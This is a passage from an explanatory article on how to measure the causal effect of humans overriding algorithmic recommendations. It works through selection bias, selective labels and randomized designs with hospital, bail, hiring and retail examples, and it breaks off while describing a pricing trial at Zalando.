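# Measuring the causal effect of human overrides of algorithmic recommendations

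## What is an override, and what should it be compared with?

An override is a final human decision that differs from the algorithmic recommendation the person saw. For example, judges override software that advises on bail, and shop managers override software that orders stock.

Suppose a hospital program reviews each patient every morning and recommends either discharge or another night on the ward. It recommends discharge for one patient, but the doctor reads the recommendation, disagrees and keeps the patient in. Three days later the patient goes home well. This doesn't show whether the override helped, because the patient might have recovered just as well at home, or might have collapsed there. Judging the override would require knowing how the patient would have fared if discharged that first morning, which nobody can observe. At best, we can estimate that missing outcome on average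 over many patients.

The letters here follow *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a study of bail decisions. A is the original recommendation, the action the algorithm proposed before the human acted. D is the final human decision. Y is the outcome. When Y takes only two values, Y = 1 is the bad one, which here means a serious complication within 30 days, at home or on the ward. Y(d) is a potential outcome, the outcome the case would have if the doctor took decision d. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(discharge) and Y(stay), but the hospital sees only Y(D), the outcome under the decision the doctor took. In a followed case, where the doctor carried out the recommendation, D equals A, so the hospital also sees Y(A), which it cannot see in an override.

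Comparing patients whose doctors overrode the algorithm with patients whose doctors followed it does not isolate the effect of the override. Doctors decide whom to keep in hospital partly on signs that also bear on how the patient will do, a problem statisticians call endogeneity. Often these signs are private information, meaning that the human knows them but the algorithm or the researcher does not. For example, the doctor may see that a patient is confused or know that the patient lives alone.

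Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides for which patients the doctor may override the algorithm, the two groups of patients are alike on average, even in characteristics that no one recorded. Z stands for whatever the researcher assigned at random, which differs between studies. In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, Z = 1 meant that the judge received the algorithm's recommendation. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned vending-machine workers to different rules on overriding.

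### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether overrides help may have any of these quantities in mind:

- The effect per override is the average of Y(D) − Y(A) over the cases that people overrode. It tells a ward whether its doctors' disagreements with the program are sound.
- The value of the override right is the average outcome when humans may override, minus the average outcome when the organisation carries out every recommendation. A manager who is thinking of locking the system needs this number.
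- The effect of showing the recommendation is the average outcome when people decide with the recommendation in view, minus the average when they decide without it. This is the number for a hospital that has yet to buy the program.

A simple identity links the effect per override to the value of the override right. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, split the expected outcome of assisted decisions into the outcome under direct implementation of the recommendations and a "response effect", the gain or loss from people's departures. If the algorithm makes a recommendation in every case, the response effect is the average of Y(D) − Y(A). In a followed case that difference is zero, since D and A are the same action. Only overrides contribute, and so

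E[Y(D)] − E[Y(A)] = Pr(D ≠ A) × E[Y(D) − Y(A) | D ≠ A].

E[ ] is an average over cases, Pr(D ≠ A) is the share of cases that people override, and the vertical bar restricts the last average to those cases. The right-hand side contains the override rate and the effect per override.

Suppose the program makes recommendations for 1,000 patients and the doctors override 200 of them. In practice, nobody can see the information in the last column.

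| Cases | Patients | Complications as the doctors decided | Complications if the hospital carried out every recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Overridden | 200 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 110 |

The effect per override is (20 − 30) / 200 = −0.05, or five fewer complications per hundred overrides. A negative effect is an improvement because Y = 1 is the bad outcome. Multiplying the effect by the override rate of 0.2 gives −0.01, which matches the fall from 11% to 10% in the bottom row.

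A value of −0.01 could equally come from 20 overrides that prevented ten complications, a much larger benefit per override. It could also come from half the doctors preventing 15 complications and the other half causing five. A hospital couldn't detect this split from either average, but if it knew of the split, it would probably want different rules for different doctors.

The identity is true by arithmetic, but its left side equals the value of the right to override only if that right affects outcomes solely through the decision D. McLaughlin and Spiess make a similar assumption about recommendations. They warn that it fails when a recommendation changes how people carry out a decision, or when D leaves out part of what the human does, such as effort or timing. For example, doctors who know they may override might read the charts more closely and catch a drug error in a patient whom they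 then discharge as recommended. The identity misses this benefit because it assigns zero to every case in which the doctor follows the recommendation.

No such formula gives the effect of showing the recommendation, because much of that effect occurs in cases where people follow it. If a doctor would have kept a patient but sees "discharge" on the screen and complies, the case counts as followed even though the program changed the decision. This influence can be large. Albright, an economist, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others, and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes.

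A decision that differs from an algorithm's recommendation is an override only if the decision-maker had seen the recommendation. In the bail trial, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and in about 25% of those where the judge had. Only the disagreements in the second group are overrides.

### Choosing the comparison

The natural comparison for an override is the original recommendation, because that action would have been taken if the human had no power to override and nothing else changed. It is also a definite action in each case and can be recorded in advance. Other comparisons are legitimate too, but they are suited to different questions and can reverse the conclusion about whether an override helped.

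An override can also be compared with what the human would have decided without the algorithm. If the doctor would have kept the patient anyway, the override had no effect by this comparison, even if it saved the patient from a dangerous discharge. Across the ward, the effect measured this way and the effect measured against the program alone can have opposite signs. In the example above, doctors who may override have a complication rate of 10%, and the program alone would have 11%. Suppose the same doctors without the program would have had 8%. Then allowing overrides is better than following the program alone, but the hospital would do better still to switch the program off. Results of this general kind are common. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that reported the performance of the human alone, the algorithm alone and the human with the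 algorithm, in which the assisted human did best in only 16.

A judge's decisions can also be compared with those of a retuned algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, point out that a bail judge may override a recommendation because the judge wants to release more or fewer defendants than the algorithm's designers did, or because the judge ranks defendants' risk differently from the algorithm. To isolate the second reason, they compare each judge with the same algorithm at the cut-off that releases the same share of defendants as the judge. Their measure is the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the people the judge released, minus the rate among those the retuned algorithm would have released. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but applies a stricter cut-off scores zero, regardless of how many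 recommendations the judge overrides.

Suppose a program recommends discharge whenever it predicts a risk of complications below 10%, but a cautious doctor keeps every patient above 7%. The doctor then overrides the program for all the patients in between. These overrides may well prevent complications compared with following the original recommendations. But they prevent no additional complications compared with a program whose cut-off is 7%, because that program would have kept the same patients. The hospital could get the same benefit by changing the cut-off. Any difference that remains after that change comes from how the doctor ranks patients, either by weighing the recorded facts differently or by using private information. Angelova and colleagues stress that private information can help or hurt, since it may be a real warning sign or just noise, like the result of a local football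 match.

Holding the release rate fixed also avoids a problem in choosing Y. A judge who detained everyone would see no misconduct, and so would score perfectly if Y measured only misconduct. When overrides are compared with the original recommendation instead, Y must count the harm of detention, or of a needless week in hospital, as well as the harm it prevents for the comparison to be fair. Angelova and colleagues can use misconduct alone because the law in the city they study lets bail judges consider nothing else. They note that their method is harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims.

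No judge ever saw the retuned algorithm's recommendations, so a decision that differs from them is not an override. A court also cannot use this comparison to predict what would happen if it installed the new cut-off and kept the judges' discretion, because, as McLaughlin and Spiess explain, people interpret a recommendation in light of how the algorithm makes recommendations overall. For example, "discharge" carries more weight from an algorithm that rarely recommends it than from one that recommends it for nearly everybody.

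### Recording the recommendation before the human acts

All of this requires knowing A, the algorithm's recommendation. Many systems store only the final decision, so their records don't show which decisions were overrides. Recomputing the recommendation later is risky, because the program may have changed or the data may now include events after the decision. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a tool for screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. A glitch had caused the tool to show call workers misestimated risk scores. A researcher who reran the corrected software would have obtained recommendations that the workers never saw, and would have misclassified some followed cases as overrides and vice versa.

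People can also change a recommendation before it reaches the decision-maker. In the court system that Angelova and colleagues describe, a pretrial services officer may, with a supervisor's approval, recommend an override before the judge rules. This happens in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. If the data included only the officer's version, a judge who agreed with it would appear to have followed the recommendation, even though both the officer and the judge had departed from the algorithm. The log should therefore record the algorithm's own output, with a time stamp, and separately record what the decision-maker saw. In an experiment, it should include the output for every case, even those where the researchers hid it.

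### Who needs the answer

Most firms still let managers override data-driven tools because managers may have private information, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), a study at a car-parts retailer. Firms can also allow overrides within limits. Zhao and colleagues worked with a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines, and assigned 553 workers to no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward changes per machine to the recommended stock.

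Amazon warehouse managers have repeatedly overridden software that allocates staff. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports their complaint that it pulls workers away from areas that need extra hands. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon staff wrote in an internal document that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing it. The company plans stricter enforcement, though it says that the system is a pilot at a few American sites and that managers still make the final staffing decisions. The staff were partly right, because Amazon can't observe how the recommended staffing would have performed when managers override it. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it couldn't compare the results with those of the managers' own choices. Enforcing a random share of the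 recommendations would allow that comparison.

The effect of overrides also matters to lawmakers, because many rules on human oversight rely on the power to override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use the system or "disregard, override or reverse the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Another clause deals with automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the article contains no test of whether overrides do so.

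These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places workforce management and the administration of justice under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one. It adds that the dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards appear.

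Whether such rules protect anyone is in dispute. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 14 relied on human discretion. These included all ten on contested American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare, where agencies, vendors and courts presented the freedom to override as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes. Green concluded that overrides typically have bad effects, and proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence for any form of human oversight before they adopt an algorithm. Part of Green's argument is that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. But whether those overrides were mistakes also depends on what the defendants would have done if released, which can't be observed when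 they are detained. This is known as the selective labels problem.

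## Why do ordinary records mislead about whether overrides help?

A hospital can record what happened to every patient and still draw the wrong conclusion about its doctors' overrides. In a new version of the discharge example, the program recommends discharge for 1,000 patients, of whom 300 are frail and 700 are robust. Doctors can see which patients are frail, but nobody enters it in the records. Keeping frail patients in the hospital lowers their risk of a serious complication from 40% to 25%, while robust patients have a 10% risk either way.

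The doctors keep 150 frail patients and 50 robust ones in hospital, and discharge the other 800 as recommended. The complication counts below are expected values, so one of them is not a whole number.

| Cases | Frail | Robust | Complications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 150 | 50 | 37.5 + 5 = 42.5 | 21.25% |
| Followed | 150 | 650 | 60 + 65 = 125 | 15.6% |

The overrides prevented complications, but the hospital's files don't show this because they contain only the totals and the rates. An analyst who compares the rates finds 5.6 percentage points more complications among the overridden patients and might wrongly advise the hospital to lock the system. If the doctors had discharged the same 200 patients, 60 of the frail and five of the robust would have had a complication, a rate of 32.5%. The overrides therefore cut the risk by an average of 11.25 percentage points. Locking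 the system would have raised the total from 167.5 complications to 190.

The analyst wrongly treated patients whose recommendations were followed as comparable to those whose recommendations were overridden. Three quarters of the patients in the overridden group were frail, compared with fewer than a fifth in the followed group.

### Splitting the observed gap

The same reasoning works for any set of cases. The records give E[Y(A) | D = A] for the followed cases and E[Y(D) | D ≠ A] for the overridden ones. The missing quantity is E[Y(A) | D ≠ A], the average outcome the overridden cases would have had under the original recommendation. Subtracting it from the observed gap and adding it back gives

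Ordinary records let us compare the average outcome when people overrode the algorithm with the average outcome when they followed it. Let A be the algorithm's recommendation, D the human's decision, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(d) the outcome that decision d would produce. The difference between the two averages is then: E[Y | D ≠ A] − E[Y | D = A] = E[Y(D) − Y(A) | D ≠ A] + { E[Y(A) | D ≠ A] − E[Y(A) | D = A] }. The first term on the right is the average effect of overriding in the cases where people did so. The term in braces is the difference in average outcomes that the two groups of cases would have had if the recommendation had been followed in all of them. Unless that term is zero, the comparison gives the wrong value for the effect of the overrides.

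The left side is the observed gap. The first term on the right is the effect per override, and the term in braces is the selection bias, which is the gap that would have existed between the two groups if the humans had followed every recommendation. For the hospital, the equation is 5.625 = −11.25 + 16.875 in percentage points.

In this example, the selection bias equals the difference in the share of frail patients between the overridden and followed groups (75% minus 18.75%) times the extra risk that a frail patient runs after discharge (30 points). The bias therefore grows as the doctors get better at picking out the frail. If all 200 overridden patients had been frail, each override would have cut the risk by 15 points, yet the overridden patients would have had a complication rate 11.25 points higher than the followed ones. If the doctors had picked 200 patients at random, about 60 would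 have been frail. Overrides would then have cut the risk by only 4.5 points on average, and the observed gap would have matched that reduction. A manager who ranked teams of doctors by the observed gap would therefore put a team that chose patients at random above a team that chose only frail patients.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. With a million patients, the analyst would estimate the 5.6-point gap very precisely, but it would still have the wrong sign.

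The bias can also make overrides look better than they are. At another hospital, doctors mostly keep in patients who ask to stay, and these patients tend to be robust. A longer stay exposes robust patients to infections and raises their risk from 10% to 15%. The risks for frail patients are the same as before. The doctors keep in 20 frail patients and 180 robust ones.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
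|---|---|---|
| Complications in overridden cases | 21.25% | 16% |
| Complications in followed cases | 15.625% | 20.5% |
| Observed gap, in points | +5.625 | −4.5 |
| Overridden patients if discharged (unseen) | 32.5% | 13% |
| Effect per override, in points | −11.25 | +3 |
| Selection bias, in points | +16.875 | −7.5 |

The second hospital's overrides seem to prevent 4.5 complications per hundred patients, but they actually cause three. Neither hospital could discover its error from these records alone. Someone who knows how the doctors choose can at least guess the direction of the bias. For instance, if doctors keep patients in hospital because they look ill, the observed gap probably makes overrides look worse than they are.

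### Why adjusting for recorded variables is not enough

The usual remedy is to compare similar patients. If the first hospital had recorded frailty, its analyst could have compared overridden and followed patients within the frail and robust groups. Among frail patients, the rate is 25% for those overridden and 40% for those followed. Among robust patients, both rates are 10%. Weighting the two differences by the shares of frail and robust patients among those overridden gives 0.75 × (−15) + 0.25 × 0 = −11.25 percentage points, which is the right answer.

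Suppose instead that the hospital records only age, and that 240 of the 300 frail patients and 140 of the 700 robust ones are over 80. In both age groups, doctors keep in half the frail patients and one in 14 of the robust ones. Among patients over 80, the complication rate is 23.8% in overridden cases and 24.4% in followed ones. Among younger patients, it is 16.4% and 11.6%. Comparing patients within age groups shrinks the gap from 5.6 points to 1.3, averaged over the overridden patients. This removes much of the bias because age is a rough guide to frailty, but overrides still look slightly harmful because doctors are more likely to keep in the frail patients within each age group.

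Adjustment works only if, among cases alike in the recorded data, the decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes. This assumption, called unconfoundedness, fails when the decision draws on private information that bears on the outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that human decision-makers may use unrecorded "intangibles", which make it impossible to impute the unseen outcomes without bias. Private information is also the usual reason for allowing overrides, so an adjusted comparison becomes less trustworthy as that reason gets stronger.

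### Selective labels

Both hospitals knew how every patient fared under the decision the doctor made. In many other settings, the decision also determines whether there is any outcome to record. Rejected job applicants, for example, leave no work record, and the problem also affects detained defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name ("label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome). In 1983, Begg and Greenes showed that estimates of a medical test's accuracy can be biased when only selected patients go on to have the definitive test, a closely related problem they called verification bias (recounted in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

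Selective labels make some disagreements much easier to judge than others. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student advising a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment data to check. Those officers had not seen the model's output, so their decisions were not overrides, but the same imbalance occurs with overrides. If a program recommends refusal and the officer lends anyway, the lender observes Y(D), and Y(A) is known without any data because a loan that nobody made cannot default. If the program recommends lending and the officer refuses, Y(A) is missing.

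Courts face the same difficulty. If a judge detains 100 defendants whom the algorithm would have released, the court records no misconduct among them, even if all 100 would have committed none after release. From the records alone, the detentions could have prevented misconduct by any number of these defendants, from none to all 100. Angelova and colleagues treat the outcomes in such cases as the missing data that their method must supply.

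Selective labels and selection bias are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. If a judge tossed a coin to decide whom to detain, the court would have no misconduct outcomes for the detained defendants. But the released defendants would be a random sample of all defendants, so their misconduct rate could be used to estimate what the detained defendants' rate would have been if they had been released. The hospital example had selection bias without selective labels, because the hospital had an outcome for every patient but the two groups were not alike.

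In practice, the two problems often occur together. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selective labels are harder to handle when a judge observes more than the recorded variables. The outcomes of released defendants then don't show how detained defendants would have behaved, even after adjusting for those variables. The problem is not limited to courts and lenders. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

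### Comparing people who override often with people who rarely do

A person's override rate depends on the cases they face as well as on their skill. Comparing the results of decision-makers who override often with the results of those who seldom do can therefore mislead, just as comparing overridden cases with followed ones can.

Consider two equally good doctors, each with 100 patients whom the program would discharge. One has 60 frail patients and the other has ten. Both doctors keep every frail patient in hospital and discharge everyone else, and the risks are the same as at the first hospital. Each override cuts a patient's risk of complications by 15 percentage points, so the doctor with 60 frail patients prevents nine complications and the other prevents 1.5. But the doctor who prevents more complications still has the higher complication rate, 19% against 11.5%, because more of that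 doctor's patients are frail. Comparing the two rates would therefore make frequent overriding look harmful.

In retail, override rates can depend strongly on circumstances. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, where software recommends markdowns and a manager in each country may set other prices. In countries where Zara owned the stores, the probability of deviating from the recommendation was 2.3% higher for each extra week that a product's stock would take to sell out, and 6.8% higher for each extra price the manager had to set. In franchise countries, managers with more prices to set showed a weak tendency to follow the software more. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the managers' behaviour largely to old habits, such as watching stock rather than revenue. The overridden prices belonged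 disproportionately to slow-selling products, which might have earned less at any price, and a simple comparison of revenue would count that difference as an effect of the overrides.

### An early attempt: hiring against a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) is a careful early attempt to learn from differences between managers. It covers 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry, test grading or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated each of them green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

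The data covered about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began. The main outcome was how long a worker stayed in the job. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. Hoffman and colleagues compared locations that adopted the test at different times and estimated that it lengthened job tenure by about 25%. This is the effect of showing managers the recommendation, so it doesn't establish whether they should have been free to override it.

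For that question they counted "exceptions". A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over an unhired green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. To calculate a pool's exception rate, they counted the unhired applicants with a better colour than each person hired, added these counts, and divided by the largest total possible in that pool. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. Two green applicants are passed over for the yellow one, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six, because each would have been hired over three green ones, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate across the pools was 22%.

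Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that if managers overruled the hiring test only when they knew better, those who made more exceptions should have hires who stayed longer. Instead, with the full set of controls, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed for about 6% less time. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the introduction of the test. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they had better information.

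One objection is that the managers faced different applicants. A manager whose green applicants happen to be weak may be right to hire yellow ones, but will still end up with workers who leave early. The firms' data also didn't record job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would look like an exception.

To address this objection, Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and adjusted for local unemployment, the number of applicants, the share hired and the mix of colours. They averaged each manager's exception rate over many pools so that a chance run of weak applicants would matter less. The pattern held when they kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a yellow hire was less likely to be the result of green applicants turning down offers. They also checked whether managers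 had accepted shorter tenure in return for higher productivity. In the data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of hires, they found no sizeable gain from exceptions.

One check in the study came close to observing the missing outcome. Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired from the same pool in a later month, so their tenure was recorded. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although this estimate was imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer than those reds. If the managers had predicted tenure better than the algorithm, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

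This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that managers' exceptions were mostly well informed, but it doesn't measure the effect per override. The comparison covers only passed-over green applicants who were still available later and were eventually hired. They may have been better than the greens who were never hired, who have no tenure to measure. Managers at the same site may also have seen differences among green applicants that the colour did not capture. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that they relied on non-random variation in how often managers made exceptions, rather than an experiment that gave only some managers discretion. They also cautioned that managers' judgment might be worth more in skilled jobs.

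### Why experience may not correct the mistake

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which a doctor can work with a machine for years without learning whether it is any good. The machine advises on a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and the doctor, who also has an independent opinion, makes each final decision. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine's judgment is better or worse than his or her own. A biopsy reveals whether the machine was right, and the doctor updates his or her belief about the machine. Without a biopsy, the doctor learns nothing about the case and the belief stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this pattern verification bias, a term borrowed from medicine.

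In an example that fits the model, the doctor is right about 80% of patients, sick or healthy, and the machine is right about either 90% or 70%. One patient in ten is sick, and the doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of disease is at least 10%. Suppose the machine is the 90% kind and the doctor has come to trust it, so the doctor orders a biopsy only when the machine flags a patient. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who are sick and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so half of the biopsies find no disease.

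Each confirmed alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third. With equal numbers of both, the doctor's trust falls, even though the machine is the better kind. Checking the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared would have restored that trust, but nobody checks them.

Once trust in the machine has fallen far enough, the doctor acts on his or her own suspicions. The biopsies now include patients whom the machine had cleared, so the doctor sees some of its correct all-clears and trust recovers. Then false alarms lower it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle continues forever when the machine is better than the doctor and the condition is rare enough. The doctor never settles whether the machine is better and keeps overruling it.

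The doctor can make the opposite mistake, trusting a worse machine, when the condition is common. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are sick, and the doctor orders a biopsy only when the chance of disease is correspondingly high. A doctor who trusts the machine sees it raise 560 correct alarms and 60 false ones, which strengthens that trust. The 240 sick patients it missed never have a biopsy. Depending on the early cases, the doctor may become permanently convinced that the machine is better or may discover the truth. In this model, the doctor does learn the truth about a better machine if the condition is common enough, and about a worse one if it is rare enough.

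Persistent overriding therefore need not come from a dislike of algorithms. People may be learning from a skewed set of cases. De Véricourt makes the point about dislike in *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work.

The result depends on the doctor ignoring the unchecked cases, which carry some information even without a biopsy. In the rare-disease example, the better machine would raise 180 alarms per 1,000 patients and the worse one 340, so a doctor who knew these rates could tell them apart by counting alarms. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor always learns the truth eventually if he or she makes full use of the unchecked cases or finds out the correct answer for every patient. Few doctors are likely to do the calculation that full use requires, and biopsies for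 everybody would be dangerous and expensive. A hospital could still follow up a random sample of the patients who had no biopsy to find out how many later proved to be ill.

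## How does random assignment reveal the effect of an override?

The hospital that misjudged its doctors' overrides could have measured their effect by forbidding overrides for a random half of its patients. When the program first recommends discharging a patient, a computer assigns the patient to one of two arms at random. In the open arm (Z = 1), the doctor may override the recommendation as usual. In the locked arm (Z = 0), the hospital discharges the patient. Thirty days later, the hospital counts the serious complications in each arm.

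This works even if nobody records frailty, because the coin toss will put about the same share of frail patients in each arm. In *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), a study counts as such an experiment only if the researcher knows the rule for assigning cases and the rule does not depend on the potential outcomes.

With the same patients and doctors as before, the complication rate is 19% in the locked arm and 16.75% in the open arm. The difference of −2.25 percentage points is the effect of letting doctors override the recommendation.

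Calculating the effect per override takes one more step. Four fifths of the patients would go home in either arm, so the coin toss changes nothing for them. The whole difference between the arms comes from the remaining fifth, whom doctors keep in when they are free to. Since the change in that fifth moves the overall average by −2.25 points, the average change within it is five times as large, or −11.25 points. This is the true effect per override, although in the hospital's ordinary records overrides had appeared to do harm, by 5.6 points.

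In symbols, let D(1) be the decision a doctor would take for a patient in the open arm. The hospital sees D(1) only for patients who land in that arm, but every patient has one. In the locked arm the decision is always A. Then

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(D(1))] − E[Y(A)] = Pr(D(1) ≠ A) × E[Y(D(1)) − Y(A) | D(1) ≠ A].

The first step holds because each arm is a random sample of all the patients. The second is the identity that links the value of the override right to the effect per override. Dividing by the override rate in the open arm gives

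effect per override = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / Pr(D ≠ A | Z = 1) = (16.75 − 19) / 0.2 = −11.25 points.

The trial also reveals the complication rate that overridden patients would have had at home, which was missing from the hospital's files. In the open arm, patients whose doctors followed the recommendation make up 80% of the total and have a complication rate of 15.625%. For the locked arm's overall rate to be 19%, the remaining 20% must have a rate of (19 − 0.8 × 15.625) / 0.2 = 32.5%. The hospital can calculate this average without knowing which patients in the locked arm the doctors would have kept.

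Selection bias returns if an analyst compares only the overridden patients in the open arm (21.25%) with the whole locked arm (19%). The comparison has to include every patient, counted in the arm the coin flip assigned them to.

### What the ratio assumes

Chance alone must decide which arm each patient enters. If a ward clerk can see the next assignment and holds back a worrying patient's file until a slot that allows overrides comes up, frail patients will collect in that arm and the selection bias that randomization is meant to remove will return. One patient's assignment must also not affect other patients' outcomes, but it may do so on a ward that is short of beds, where a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another.

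The ratio also assumes that forbidding overrides affects patients only by stopping overrides. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Imbens and Angrist (1994) point out in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* that it can fail even in a perfectly randomised trial. Suppose doctors in the locked arm telephone the frail patients they would have kept in hospital, and the calls lower these patients' risk at home from 40% to 34%. With 150 such patients per 1,000, the calls prevent nine complications, and the locked arm's rate falls to 18.1%. The difference between the arms shrinks to −1.35 points and the ratio to −6.75. A night in hospital still lowers these patients' risk by 15 points compared with a discharge without a call, but the difference between the arms no longer reflects all of that benefit.

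The difference of −1.35 points is still useful because it measures what the hospital would give up by locking the system if its doctors would otherwise keep deciding when to override. Only the division is wrong, because it treats the whole difference between the arms as an effect of the overrides, including any part that comes from doctors catching drug errors because the power to override makes them read charts more closely.

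Finally, the ratio assumes that doctors make no overrides in the locked arm. The result then applies to every patient whose recommendation doctors override when they are free to. Imbens and Angrist discuss the general case, in which nobody gets a treatment under one value of the instrument. In that case, the ratio is the average effect among all who get it under the other value. Here the treatment is the override and the instrument is the coin toss.

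### When some overrides get through

Few hospitals would lock the system completely. Suppose the medical director can grant exceptions in the locked arm, and does so for 50 frail patients in every 1,000. Those exceptions prevent 7.5 complications, so the locked arm's rate is 18.25% and the difference between the arms is −1.5 points. The lock has now removed only 15 overrides per 100 patients, so the divisor has to be the gap between the two override rates:

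The estimated effect of an override is the difference in average outcomes between the two randomly assigned groups, divided by the difference in their override rates: (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (Pr(D ≠ A | Z = 1) − Pr(D ≠ A | Z = 0)) = −1.5 / 0.15 = −10 points.

This is correct for the 150 patients whose treatment depended on the coin, of whom 100 were frail and 50 robust. It leaves out the 50 whom the director let through, for whom an extra night was worth 15 points. Imbens and Angrist called this kind of quantity a local average treatment effect, which is the average effect in the cases where the instrument changed the decision. One of their examples is the Vietnam War draft lottery in the United States. Comparing the later earnings of men with low and high lottery numbers gives the effect of military service on men who served because of their number. It doesn't measure the effect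 on volunteers, who would have served anyway.

With overrides in both arms, the ratio needs another condition, called monotonicity: the instrument must push every decision it changes in the same direction. A lock that doctors can sometimes bypass will usually meet this condition, since a doctor is unlikely to keep a patient in the hospital only when overrides are forbidden. A prompt is more likely to violate it. Suppose the screen explains the program's reasons before the doctor decides. For every 1,000 patients, the explanation dissuades doctors from 60 overrides that would each have cut the risk of complications by 5 percentage points, but alarms them into making 20 new ones that each cut it by 15 points. The lost overrides would have prevented three complications and the new ones prevent three, so the arms have equal complication rates and the ratio is zero, although every override in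 the example helps on average. Imbens and Angrist note that monotonicity can't be tested from the data, so researchers have to argue for it case by case.

### Four things a hospital could randomise

A hospital can randomize at several points between the recommendation and the outcome. These designs give different estimates even with the same doctors and patients, because each design measures the effect in a different set of cases.

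| What the hospital assigns at random | Cases in which it measures the effect | Average effect of keeping them in, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The right to override | Patients whom doctors override when free to | −11.25 |
| Which requested overrides to carry out | Patients for whom doctors request an override | −11.25 |
| A form that doctors must fill in to override | Patients whom doctors override only if there is no form | −7.5 |
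| The recommendation on the screen | Patients whose doctors go along with whatever it recommends | −3.75 |

The trial already described randomises the right to override. It is the only one of these designs that directly compares the two policies a manager is choosing between, so it measures the full effect of removing that right.

In a trial of requests, every doctor may ask for an override, and the hospital carries out a random share of the requests. Whether the request is granted or refused, the patient is someone a doctor wanted to keep in hospital. The complication rate is 21.25% for patients whose request is granted and 32.5% for those whose request is refused, so the effect of an override is the difference, −11.25 points, with no division needed. Multiplying this by the request rate of 20% recovers the value of the override right, −2.25 points, provided that the right affects outcomes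 only through overrides. Because the hospital knows which patients the requests were for in both groups, it can also compare the effects across doctors or stated reasons.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets the prices, and managers who specialise in one part of the range can propose a deeper discount. For 15 days, the researchers blocked these proposals in a random half of the product groups.

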